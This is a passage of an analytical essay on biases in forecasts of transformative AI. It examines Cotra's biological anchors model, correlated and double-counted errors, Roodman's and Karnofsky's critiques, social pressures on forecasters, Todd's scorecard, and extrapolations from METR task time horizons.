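Suppose five inputs each contain an error worth three years, and nobody knows in which direction. If the directions are independent, like coin tosses, the errors partly cancel. The chance that the net error is only three years is five in eight, and the chance that it is the full fifteen is one in sixteen. The typical error, measured as the root mean square, is

$$3\sqrt{5} \approx 6.7 \text{ years}$$

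If all five errors are in the same direction, they add up to fifteen years. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the typical total error is 3√(5 + 20ρ) years, so a correlation of only 0.25 raises it to 9.5 years.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes Cotra's inaccurate forecast to a large error about algorithms and a few smaller errors in the same direction. This is mostly right, but she also projected too much spending up to 2025, which pushed the forecast the other way, toward earlier dates.

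Errors with a common cause tend to go in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, and Todd often put his own forecasts halfway between that trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too slow. But forecasters don't always err together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was right or fairly close on four of the five benchmarks it discusses. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

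Repeated caution also pushes errors in the same direction, even when the inputs are independent. A forecaster might pick a slightly cautious value for each of five equally important inputs, at the 70th percentile on the side that delays AI. Each choice looks reasonable, but the five inputs are unlikely to all delay AI that much, so the resulting date is at about the 88th percentile of the forecaster's own distribution.

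Rounding growth rates down has a similar effect. Suppose the best estimates are that spending grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, computation per dollar by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 3.0. An analyst who rounds these to 2.2, 1.3 and 2.2 lengthens the time needed to gain twelve orders of magnitude of effective computation from 11.6 years to 15. If the analyst then adds two years for unknown problems, the forecast includes four cautious adjustments. Cotra similarly lengthened the measured halving time for algorithms, and described both her long-horizon anchor and her 10% probability of no TAI this century as conservative.

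### Changing the inputs

Analysts can rerun the model with better inputs instead of adding up years by hand, since the model calculates how the errors interact. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts about every quarter. Three months after the model's release, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

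This works only if the model has an input for whatever is wrong. For example, raising the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model does little unless the forecaster also raises the ceiling on that progress. It also matters whether an input is a best guess or an upper bound. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* objects that Cotra's spending forecast assumes a transparent incentive to build a transformative model, an assumption that seems more like an upper bound than a median. A forecast that uses several such upper bounds for spending will be too early, even if each value is possible.

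In a comment on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo argued for modifying her model instead of averaging it with others. He thought it was a mistake to take the midpoint between the date from her model and one from extrapolating world output. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can instead raise the model's compute requirement and replace its rate of algorithmic progress with an estimate of how fast data collection will improve. Unlike the midpoint, the resulting forecast follows from someone's beliefs.

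This is good advice if the objection can be expressed in the model. It helps less if someone doubts that comparing computation required with computation available can predict AI at all, because every modified version would have the same flaw. A separate method then gives some protection, since its errors may have different causes. Kokotajlo doesn't strictly follow his own advice, since in 2025 he also put some weight on revenue trends and his intuition.

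### Adding a missing mechanism

Davidson's feedback loop is the main example of adding a mechanism to Cotra's model. Epoch AI's GATE, a later model with a similar loop, gives 2034 with its median settings. Adding a real mechanism can still bias a forecast if the modeller leaves out whatever limits it.

The AI Futures Project made this mistake in the model behind *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The model included AI's help with research but left out the computation that experiments need. In the model, if AI doubled research output, progress stayed twice as fast indefinitely, although good ideas get harder to find. The replacement model moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a weaker effect of automation, one from including experiments, one from slower growth in computation and staff, and one from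 revised parameters.

The new model may have overcorrected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI has progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026 at under 4%. They considered several explanations but couldn't establish which part of the model was wrong.

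In the meantime, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the observed acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027 for an AI that can replace all human AI researchers. The median was later when they also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2 times in May. Filtering is a quick way to use the new evidence, but it assumes that at least some of the model's existing settings are right. If the model needs a different equation, the remaining simulations may match the evidence for the wrong reason.

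### Counting the same thing twice

Measured progress may already include help from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. A forecaster who multiplies that pace by 1.7 to account for AI's help counts the help twice and gets 3.2 times the earlier pace.

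At the average growth rate since 2020, the medium-horizon anchor was 5.1 years away in 2026. It would be 2.7 years away if the whole industry sustained 1.9 times that rate, and 1.6 years away at 3.2 times. The double counting therefore makes the forecast about a year too early.

The AI Futures Project found a version of this mistake in its own code. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model had used the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, which made its dates too early. To correct for this, a forecaster has to know how much AI contributes to progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying this is hard to determine.

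Forecasters can also count a lower bar for TAI more than once. If automating AI research is enough, the system may need fewer of a brain's abilities, and its feedback may come sooner. If a forecaster therefore makes the model ten times slower, the requirement falls by 1.8 orders of magnitude, and shortening the horizon from 32 seconds to one lowers it by another 1.5. At Cotra's post-2025 growth rate, the two changes together bring the forecast forward by about eight and a half years. Subtracting more years because TAI might only require automated AI research would count the lower bar again. The two changes also aren't independent, because the forecaster has to reverse both if the bar turns out to be too low.

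Pessimistic forecasts can double-count obstacles in the same way. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of conditions, starting with a 60% chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms in time. A commenter objected that this 60% already accounts for all the ways complicated projects go wrong, but later steps lower the probability again because the algorithms might not work in a realistic time. If a second step repeats the same 40% risk of failure, the chance of success falls from 60% to 36% without any new obstacle.

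### Earliest date, latest date or a mixture

The right way to combine two estimates depends on how the events are related. Suppose one development has a 40% chance of happening by 2040 and another has a 20% chance.

| What TAI requires | If the two are independent | If they depend on each other as closely as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Either one (the earliest date) | 52% | 40% |
| Both (the latest date) | 8% | 20% |
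| One of them, but nobody knows which (an equal mixture) | 30% | 30% |

Cotra's average over the anchors is a mixture, and her weights already account for developers choosing the route that needs the least compute. Yudkowsky's argument for shorter timelines, as Alexander reads it, uses the earliest date, because either quick success for deep learning or a better method would be enough. For obstacles such as data and reliability, the latest date applies, because a developer has to overcome all of them.

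A full forecast needs both operations. The date for each route is the latest of its conditions, and TAI arrives on the earliest of those dates:

$$T = \min_{\text{routes}} \; \max(\text{computation},\ \text{data},\ \text{reliability},\ \dots)$$

Suppose developers can afford to train a single large model in 2045 but lack suitable data until 2050, and can afford a group of smaller systems in 2040 but can't make them reliable until 2048. TAI then arrives in 2048 by the second route. An analyst who adds up the biases would start from 2045, subtract five years for the cheaper route, add five for data and eight for reliability, and get 2053. That sum treats the two delays as consecutive steps on one route, when developers can work on both routes at once.

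Under this formula, brainstorming can also bias a forecast, because each added route can only make the date earlier and each added condition can only make it later. Someone who thinks of ten independent conditions and gives each a 60% chance gets a 0.6% chance that all ten are met, even though no single estimate is especially pessimistic.

### Roodman's criticism of the mixture

The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in 2020, criticised it for averaging frameworks that contradict one another. He argued that the frameworks should agree because they are all meant to measure the same quantity, and that averaging discards this information. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst combines independent measurements by multiplying their probability distributions and rescaling the result to add up to one.

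Averaging the distributions and multiplying them can give very different answers. Suppose one framework puts the requirement at 10³¹ FLOP and another at 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. An equal mixture has two peaks and gives a 25% chance that 10³¹ FLOP is enough. Multiplying the distributions gives a single peak around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and lowers that chance to below 1%. As Roodman acknowledged, the multiplied estimate falls in a range that is unlikely under both frameworks.

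Several readers replied that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will be like, rather than measurements. The system can't need both a short horizon and a long one, so one hypothesis must be false and multiplying them makes no sense. This is a good defence of the mixture. In the example, multiplying would nearly remove the early dates that mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

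Roodman didn't want anyone to apply the multiplication mechanically, though. He used it to argue for a single framework that explains why the others disagree. His proposal has two levels of training. A network learns its parameters, as an animal does while growing up, and researchers try different designs, as evolution does. If one full training run took 10²⁸ FLOP and researchers needed a thousand such runs to find a design that works, the total would be 10³¹ FLOP. The lifetime and evolution anchors then describe two parts of the same process, so evidence about one part also improves the estimate of the whole.

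His criticism fits the AI Futures Project's newer forecasts better than Cotra's, because the group's methods all measure the same quantity. By August 2026 it had three ways to estimate the computation needed for an automated coder, using the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The group still combined the estimates as a weighted mixture, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave nearly the same date. But the methods share much of the same model and the same person's guesses, and the group admits it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its views. Multiplying the distributions as if they were independent would therefore have made the forecast far too confident.

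### Widening the distribution

A forecaster who knows a model is unreliable but can't tell which way it errs can keep the median and widen the distribution. Kokotajlo did this in December 2025. He had reasons to choose an earlier date than the model's, based on intuition and some private information, but also reasons to choose a later one, including general caution and the prospect that companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. He kept the median and raised both tails, to about a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

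Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, thought the 2026 model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Because these probabilities were all above 50%, either widening the distribution or moving the whole forecast later would lower them. Only the probabilities for early dates could distinguish the two changes, since widening would raise those. Halstead did say that unknown problems should push the median later.

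Analysts should widen the forecast's distribution when the errors could go either way. Once the evidence shows the direction of an error, as it has for Cotra's growth rates, they should also shift the median.

### Using the model only for bounds

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms of Cotra's model but still finds it useful. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build TAI through one enormous run of trial and error. He expects limited AI systems to become profitable first, bringing in money and data. They would then take on broader work until some combination of them could automate science.

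Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and produce a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so he doesn't treat its median as the most likely date, but he thinks the model can still show which probabilities would be hard to defend. Kokotajlo, in his comment on the draft, praised the model by comparing it to climate models, because it represents causes where other methods only extend a trend.

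| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could understand | Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | 18% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | About 57% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | 78% |

The ranges are not error bars around a date. They describe how far another reasonable person's probability could be from his own.

He ruled out a probability below 10% for 2036 because he thought the model contained concrete scenarios in which enough computation would be affordable, and that profitable AI might attract investment that sped up progress. But each scenario needed several uncertain things to go right. If long-horizon training proved necessary, it would probably still cost too much, and 15 years might not be enough to assemble the data and environments. He also saw no particular reason to expect a completely different method by then, so he ruled out anything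 above 50%.

The model projects enough computation by 2060 for some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. Researchers would also have had 40 years to work on other obstacles, about as long as the time since the Apple IIe was released. Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then, which he translated into a 50% probability of arrival after a deduction for the burden of proof. By 2100, developers could afford as much computation as evolution used, and researchers would have had more time than has passed since programmable digital computers were invented. He would be significantly surprised if TAI had not arrived by that date.

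In late 2026, the lower limits seem likely to hold, but the upper limit for 2036 may be too low. Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, in Astral Codex Ten, gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. That implies about a 55% chance by 2036, and his forecast reaches Karnofsky's 75% limit for 2060 about 15 years early. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

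These events are close enough to the automation of science Karnofsky had in mind to show that well-informed people now defend probabilities he found hard to understand.

Others are more cautious. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. But even Erdil's estimate of a 30% chance of fully automated remote work within ten years of 2025 is well inside Karnofsky's range for 2036, at three times its lower limit.

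The upper limit failed mainly because it depended on Cotra's trends. Karnofsky admitted that her estimates were rough, but didn't expect better ones to change the picture radically. At the growth observed since 2020, the long-horizon anchor comes within reach in about 2034, and the evolution anchor three or four years later. The abundant computation he expected by 2060 could therefore arrive before 2036. But he also wanted decades for solving other problems, and those won't have passed by 2036. With corrected trends, his argument therefore supports a probability for 2036 between his original figures for 2036 and 2060. A higher probability requires other evidence, such as what AI systems can already do.

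The lower limits for 2060 and 2100 depend on a different assumption, that researchers will find a working design given enough computation and time. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) questions whether the architectures of that year would scale to general intelligence and argues that nobody knows how to specify which designs a search should cover. If these doubts are right, even as much computation as evolution used might not be enough. Progress since 2022 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

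## Do forecasters' own habits push the adjustment one way?

Forecasters can adjust the probability a model gives them before settling on a final one, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Karnofsky found the arguments that the dates in Cotra's report are too late more convincing than the arguments that they are too early. He kept similar dates anyway because he prefers to err on the side of a later date.

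Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 shows how much this preference can matter. He writes that the "mild surprise" behind that figure would mean 60% to 65% on most topics, so he took off 10 to 15 points for the burden of proof. Cotra's model gives about 57% for that year. His probability started above the model's, as one would expect from someone who thinks the model errs late, and the deduction took it below. Her curve rises by nearly two points a year before 2050 and by a little under one point a year in the following decade, so deducting 10 to 15 points shifts the forecast by something like ten years, about as much as the error in the growth rate does.

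### Does a burden of proof belong in a probability?

Lowering the probability of transformative AI by 2060 from 62.5% to 50% changes the odds from 5:3 to 1:1. Evidence would justify this if it were about 1.7 times as likely in a world without transformative AI by 2060 as in a world with it. A burden of proof can reflect such evidence, since most predictions of a radically different future have failed. But that track record is a reason to start from a low probability. Someone who arrives at 60% to 65% after considering everything should already have included it, so lowering the estimate for it again would count it twice.

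If the burden of proof is instead about how sure people should be before they act, it should be applied to the decision rather than the forecast. Suppose a $10 million research programme would be worth $100 million if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and nothing otherwise. The programme breaks even if the probability of arrival by then is 10%, but a careful funder might require at least 20%. If the forecaster believes the probability is 25% but reports 15% out of caution, the funder will reject the programme even though the forecaster's real estimate meets the 20% threshold.

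A cautious probability also can't suit everyone who uses it, because people preparing for AI's dangers would rather expect them too early than too late, while people worried about looking foolish prefer the opposite.

Open Philanthropy's record suggests that a funder can act without assigning a high probability to human-level AI arriving soon. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion Yudkowsky started, one commenter credits the foundation with putting a lot of effort into AI between 2016 and 2020 because it thought there was a real chance of human-level AI within two decades, which was enough given the stakes.

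### Pressure from other people

In 2022 Cotra described the pressures on her own forecast. A larger revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, so she had a reason to move too little and hope that her first view would turn out right. But most of her friends and colleagues felt strongly that AI would come soon, which helped justify their decision to build careers around its risks. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have said they were too early. She admitted being less curious about their objections than she should have been and spending most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moves fast.

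She didn't know how to correct for these two pressures because she couldn't tell which was stronger. Her probability for 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%, roughly a threefold increase in the odds. If the wish to protect her reputation had halved the update, measured on a logarithmic scale, the full update would have been about ninefold and the probability 62%. If her social circle had doubled the update, the right probability would have been 24%.

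The direction of the criticism also depends on the audience. When Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI company leaders.

Funders can also put pressure on forecasters. Yudkowsky charges that Open Philanthropy's median timeline of about 30 years controlled its grants and drowned out people who expected AI sooner. A researcher whose institute had received Open Philanthropy funding replied that the foundation's staff once refused to tell him their view because they didn't want grantees to adapt to it. He conceded that some people may have conformed anyway.

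Another reply in the same discussion describes a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation. They took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important without concluding it was dangerous. If many forecasters kept early dates private, published forecasts would be later than the dates forecasters believed.

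Slow publication has a similar effect. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model says its basic argument existed by December 2021, but the report came out in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT. The engineer attributes the delay to feedback and checking, which is more plausible than suppression, but readers still saw the model's shorter timeline a year late.

A series of revisions in the same direction is one sign of slow updating. As Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), anyone who can predict which way the next piece of information will move them should already have moved. Cotra's dates have moved earlier more than once, and Zvi writes that many of the revisions in November 2026 look like updates people should have made months before. But three revisions in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and forecasters who read the same news will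 revise together. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which doesn't fit a steady reluctance to update.

### Is strong AI always thirty years away?

Yudkowsky also cites the writer Charles Platt's rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. If that were true, the forecast date would depend more on what sounds reasonable than on facts about AI. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, fits the rule exactly. The table compares it with other well-known forecasts, including one that Yudkowsky made as a teenager.

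| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | 24 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |

Only two of the seven are thirty years ahead. One is from Vinge, a science fiction writer who knew Platt's rule and may have been alluding to it. He also gave a more careful range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

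Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all based their dates on the brain. Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They did so in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow. In 2001, Kurzweil used a figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and based his forecast on when a $1,000 computer would match it. Yudkowsky adds an anonymous estimate from about 2006 that evolution had used some 10⁴³ operations, which its author took to mean that AI was far off. He thinks they all made the same mistake, because a machine will use computation so differently from a brain that the comparison is almost useless for forecasting. He points out that a brain also runs on 20 watts, yet nobody forecasts AI from the date when computers could draw 20 watts.

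However, this history is less damning than it looks. Some readers of Moravec's book found that he expected a supercomputer to match the brain's power before 2010, but a $1,000 computer to do so only by 2030. They think he expected human-level machines between those dates or close to 2030. If they are right, his forecast is still open. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which is also still open. Both could prove more accurate than Cotra's 2050.

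That wouldn't vindicate their method, because they may have made errors that cancel out. They left out training, which makes a forecast too early. But they also assumed the relevant computer would cost $1,000, which makes a forecast too late, since OpenAI spent about 400,000 times as much on training GPT-4.5.

Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that Moravec's 2010 date was too early. The failures Yudkowsky lists, including Moravec's, therefore don't support his view that Cotra's date is too late.

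Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions and found a cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, rather than at a constant thirty years, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts. The study found no support for the idea that experts predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the cluster a persistent bias.

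But not every forecaster belongs to the cluster. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces a poll from the early 1970s in which a quarter of the answers were "more than 50 years". At a 2006 conference that many prominent AI researchers attended, 41% gave the same answer when asked when machines would be able to simulate human intelligence.

Matthew Barnett tested Platt's rule by fitting a line to past predictions. The fit was poor, but it improved when he removed every prediction later than 2100, which left a median forecast of 25 years away. That cutoff affects recent forecasts more than old ones, since it keeps 1960 forecasts of up to 140 years but 2020 forecasts of only up to 80. The weaker claim that the expected date keeps receding has some support. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), most surveys had given dates between 2035 and 2050, but after 2016 most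 gave dates between 2040 and 2070.

### Was Cotra's model tuned to give 2050?

Yudkowsky suspected that loosely determined inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had let Cotra's model arrive at thirty years. In his essay, written as a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. That is a good answer if it's true, because a date that stays fixed as the years pass doesn't follow Platt's rule, even if it is thirty years away when published.

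The inputs leave room for tuning, but that isn't evidence that forecasters tuned them. When Alexander tried his own weights, lower spending, slower economic growth and different halving times, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Hobbhahn's changes gave a much earlier date, and the superforecasters' changes gave a much later one. Cotra's most doubtful choice, lengthening the halving time for algorithms, moves the date by only three or four years in a simple calculation. Her 2022 revision also shortened the expected wait by twelve years, though only two years had passed, which is the opposite of what someone attached to a thirty-year wait would do.

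A forecaster can still bias an estimate towards the date they expect without meaning to. If the first run of a model gives 2150, the forecaster will look hard for a mistake, but if it gives 2050, they may stop checking. The errors that remain are then the ones that lead to a believable answer.

### Which errors do people look for?

Critics can select errors in the same way. Hobbhahn tried to guard against this by collecting his disagreements with Cotra's report, he says, before he knew which way they would move the date. He writes that he would have argued for a later date if they had pointed to one. One of his changes, a slower fall in the price of computation, does move the date later.

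Forecasters who don't choose arguments for their conclusion can still notice some errors more easily than others. Suppose a model contains ten errors worth three years each, five making its date too late and five making it too early, so that they cancel out and the date is right. A critic who mostly reads people with short timelines finds four of the errors that make the date too late and two of those that make it too early. Correcting all six makes the date six years too early, even though every correction is valid. It would help to also ask people who expect a later date which errors they see.

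The graph published with *AI 2027* had an error in its forecast of how fast AI's coding time horizon would grow. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as the corrected forecast predicted. Whether the forecast was too early therefore depends on which version is used.

### Todd's scorecard

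In an October 2026 article, Todd tested whether forecasters tend to err in one direction by checking their predictions against 18 months of progress. He scored his March 2025 article and the formal forecasts he made after joining LEAP, a forecasting panel, in August 2025. He compared them with forecasts from superforecasters, AI experts, the public and the leaders of AI companies. The table gives his main examples.

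| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
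| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred.

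Todd attributes part of his error to thinking in percentage points. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who adds two points a year expects 10% three years later, but another three doublings give 32%. People who make this mistake will underestimate progress whenever scores on a benchmark are still low.

The results are good evidence that forecasters in 2025 underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, but the ranking of the groups may not last. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament that supplied inputs for Cotra's model. Superforecasters also don't always expect slower progress than experts. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median date for AI to beat them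 at forecasting was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

Todd's examples are also not independent, because most of them result from the same faster trend since 2024. Forecasters were right about whether the economy has changed, which is the question closest to Cotra's definition of transformative AI. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were correct, but says those who predicted a transformed world still have to explain why growth and job losses haven't appeared.

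The scorecard is therefore hard to turn into a correction in years. Counting from August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take about five times as long to reach the mid-90s as they did. The typical forecast for time horizons was too slow by a factor of two, and the superforecasters' revenue forecast was too slow by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing a 15-year wait for transformative AI by these factors gives three years, seven and a half, or ten. The GDP forecasts give no reason to shorten the wait.

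Forecasters have also changed their habits. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Anyone who shortens a late-2026 forecast by a few years because forecasters were too slow in 2025 may be correcting an error the forecaster has already fixed.

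## Do forecasts anchored to measured AI abilities have the same biases?

Cotra used the brain as an anchor because no AI in 2020 could do much of the work she wanted to forecast. By 2025, AI could do enough of it for forecasters to measure progress and extend the trend. The AI Futures Project argues in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that such trends are better evidence of how much computation is required than comparisons with the brain. Its model still forecasts effective compute, but it estimates how much is required from the task time horizons that METR measures.

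Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR measures AI abilities. METR combines three sets of tasks, which range from software steps that take a person one second to research problems that take an expert eight hours. It times human experts on the tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and finds the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. This puts models from 2019 and 2025 on one scale, which most benchmarks can't do because new models soon get nearly full marks on them.

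### From a time horizon to a date

The model's first milestone is the automated coder, which could replace a company's programmers. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Take the best system's current horizon and choose the horizon that an automated coder would need.
2. Use past systems to work out how much effective compute has to grow for each doubling of the horizon. The number of doublings still needed then gives the compute requirement.
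3. Project the growth of chips, research staff and algorithms, with some slowing as money, energy or recruits run short.
4. Speed up algorithmic progress as AI takes over more of the coding, much as in Davidson's feedback loop.
5. Repeat with many values for the uncertain inputs to get a distribution of dates.

Leave out the feedback in step 4, and suppose that n doublings remain and the horizon has been doubling r times a year. If effective compute grew by g_past orders of magnitude a year over that period and will grow by g_future from now on, the wait is

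$$T = \frac{n}{r} \times \frac{g_{\text{past}}}{g_{\text{future}}}$$

Only the ratio of the two growth rates matters. An analyst who underestimates past and future algorithmic progress as much as Cotra did will estimate both a lower requirement and slower growth, and the two errors cancel, leaving the forecast date unchanged. Anchoring to measured AI abilities therefore removes the largest error in her trends. It also avoids having to guess the brain's speed and the effective horizon length.

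Anchoring forecasts to measured abilities also reduces the problem of obstacles that the forecasting model leaves out. Developers had to find data and build training environments for every system on METR's graph, so any difficulty they had has already slowed the trend.

A future change in the growth of effective compute still matters as much as before. If it grows half as fast from now on, the wait doubles. Data could also become scarcer. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, which is partly why Lifland moved his own date later.

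Forecasts that extrapolate measured abilities can also be too late. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that horizons double every 170 days and estimated that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, or 8.6 doublings from a starting point of about 26 minutes. On that trend, the 80% horizon would have reached three hours around the end of November 2026, but it did so in April, in about half the expected time.

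### Does the trend bend upward?

The AI Futures Project expects the horizon's doublings to get faster, even without any help from automated research. It argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some date. If the horizon kept doubling at regular intervals, it would always remain finite.

If the first doubling takes time d and each one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, n doublings take

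$$T = d\,\frac{1-q^{\,n}}{1-q}$$

The table applies this to an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the figure given for one of the best models of late 2025 in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each 10% shorter |
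|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 5.0 years | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 working year | 7.1 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 working years | 8.0 years | 4.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 working years | 10.9 years | 6.3 years | 2.9 years |

The effect is similar with Kokotajlo's own settings. In December 2025 he found that a steady trend would put the automated coder in 2034, five years later than the bending trend he preferred. But with the four-month doubling time seen since 2024, even the steady trend gave 2030. The shape of the curve therefore changes the forecast by about five years if the recent speed-up is temporary and by about one year if it lasts.

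Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves on four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's horizons. It attributes the change to reasoning models. Kokotajlo didn't take the steeper slope since 2024 as evidence that the bend had started, because other benchmarks that nobody expects to shoot to infinity had sped up too. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had started to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which they couldn't keep expanding so fast once it took up most of their training compute.

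*METR Time Horizons* makes the same prediction. It reports that horizons had grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and that the pace would probably drop in 2026 or 2027. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic goes against this, but METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research, so it isn't evidence that horizon growth speeds up without that help.

### How long a task is long enough?

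Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need for a company to do without programmers. Kokotajlo asked whether a month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years. On a steady trend, AI would reach those two horizons three to six years apart. On the bending trend, the gap is less than a year, so the choice of horizon matters little to a forecaster who is sure of the bend.

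In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a four-month doubling time. Those six months are over a third of the change he made to his forecast at the time. New measurements can't settle whether he was right, because the requirement is a judgment about programming work that METR doesn't observe.

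The chosen success rate also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If its risk of failing had been the same in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. Models evidently fail some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, so making them reliable may take longer than the constant-risk calculation suggests.

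The measurements are also becoming less reliable for long tasks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that most of the original tasks take people eight hours or less and that the best models could already do many of them. The upper limit on Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of long tasks. Kokotajlo also noticed that the people timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled. They finish faster, so those tasks look shorter than they would for an average programmer, which understates AI progress.

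### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

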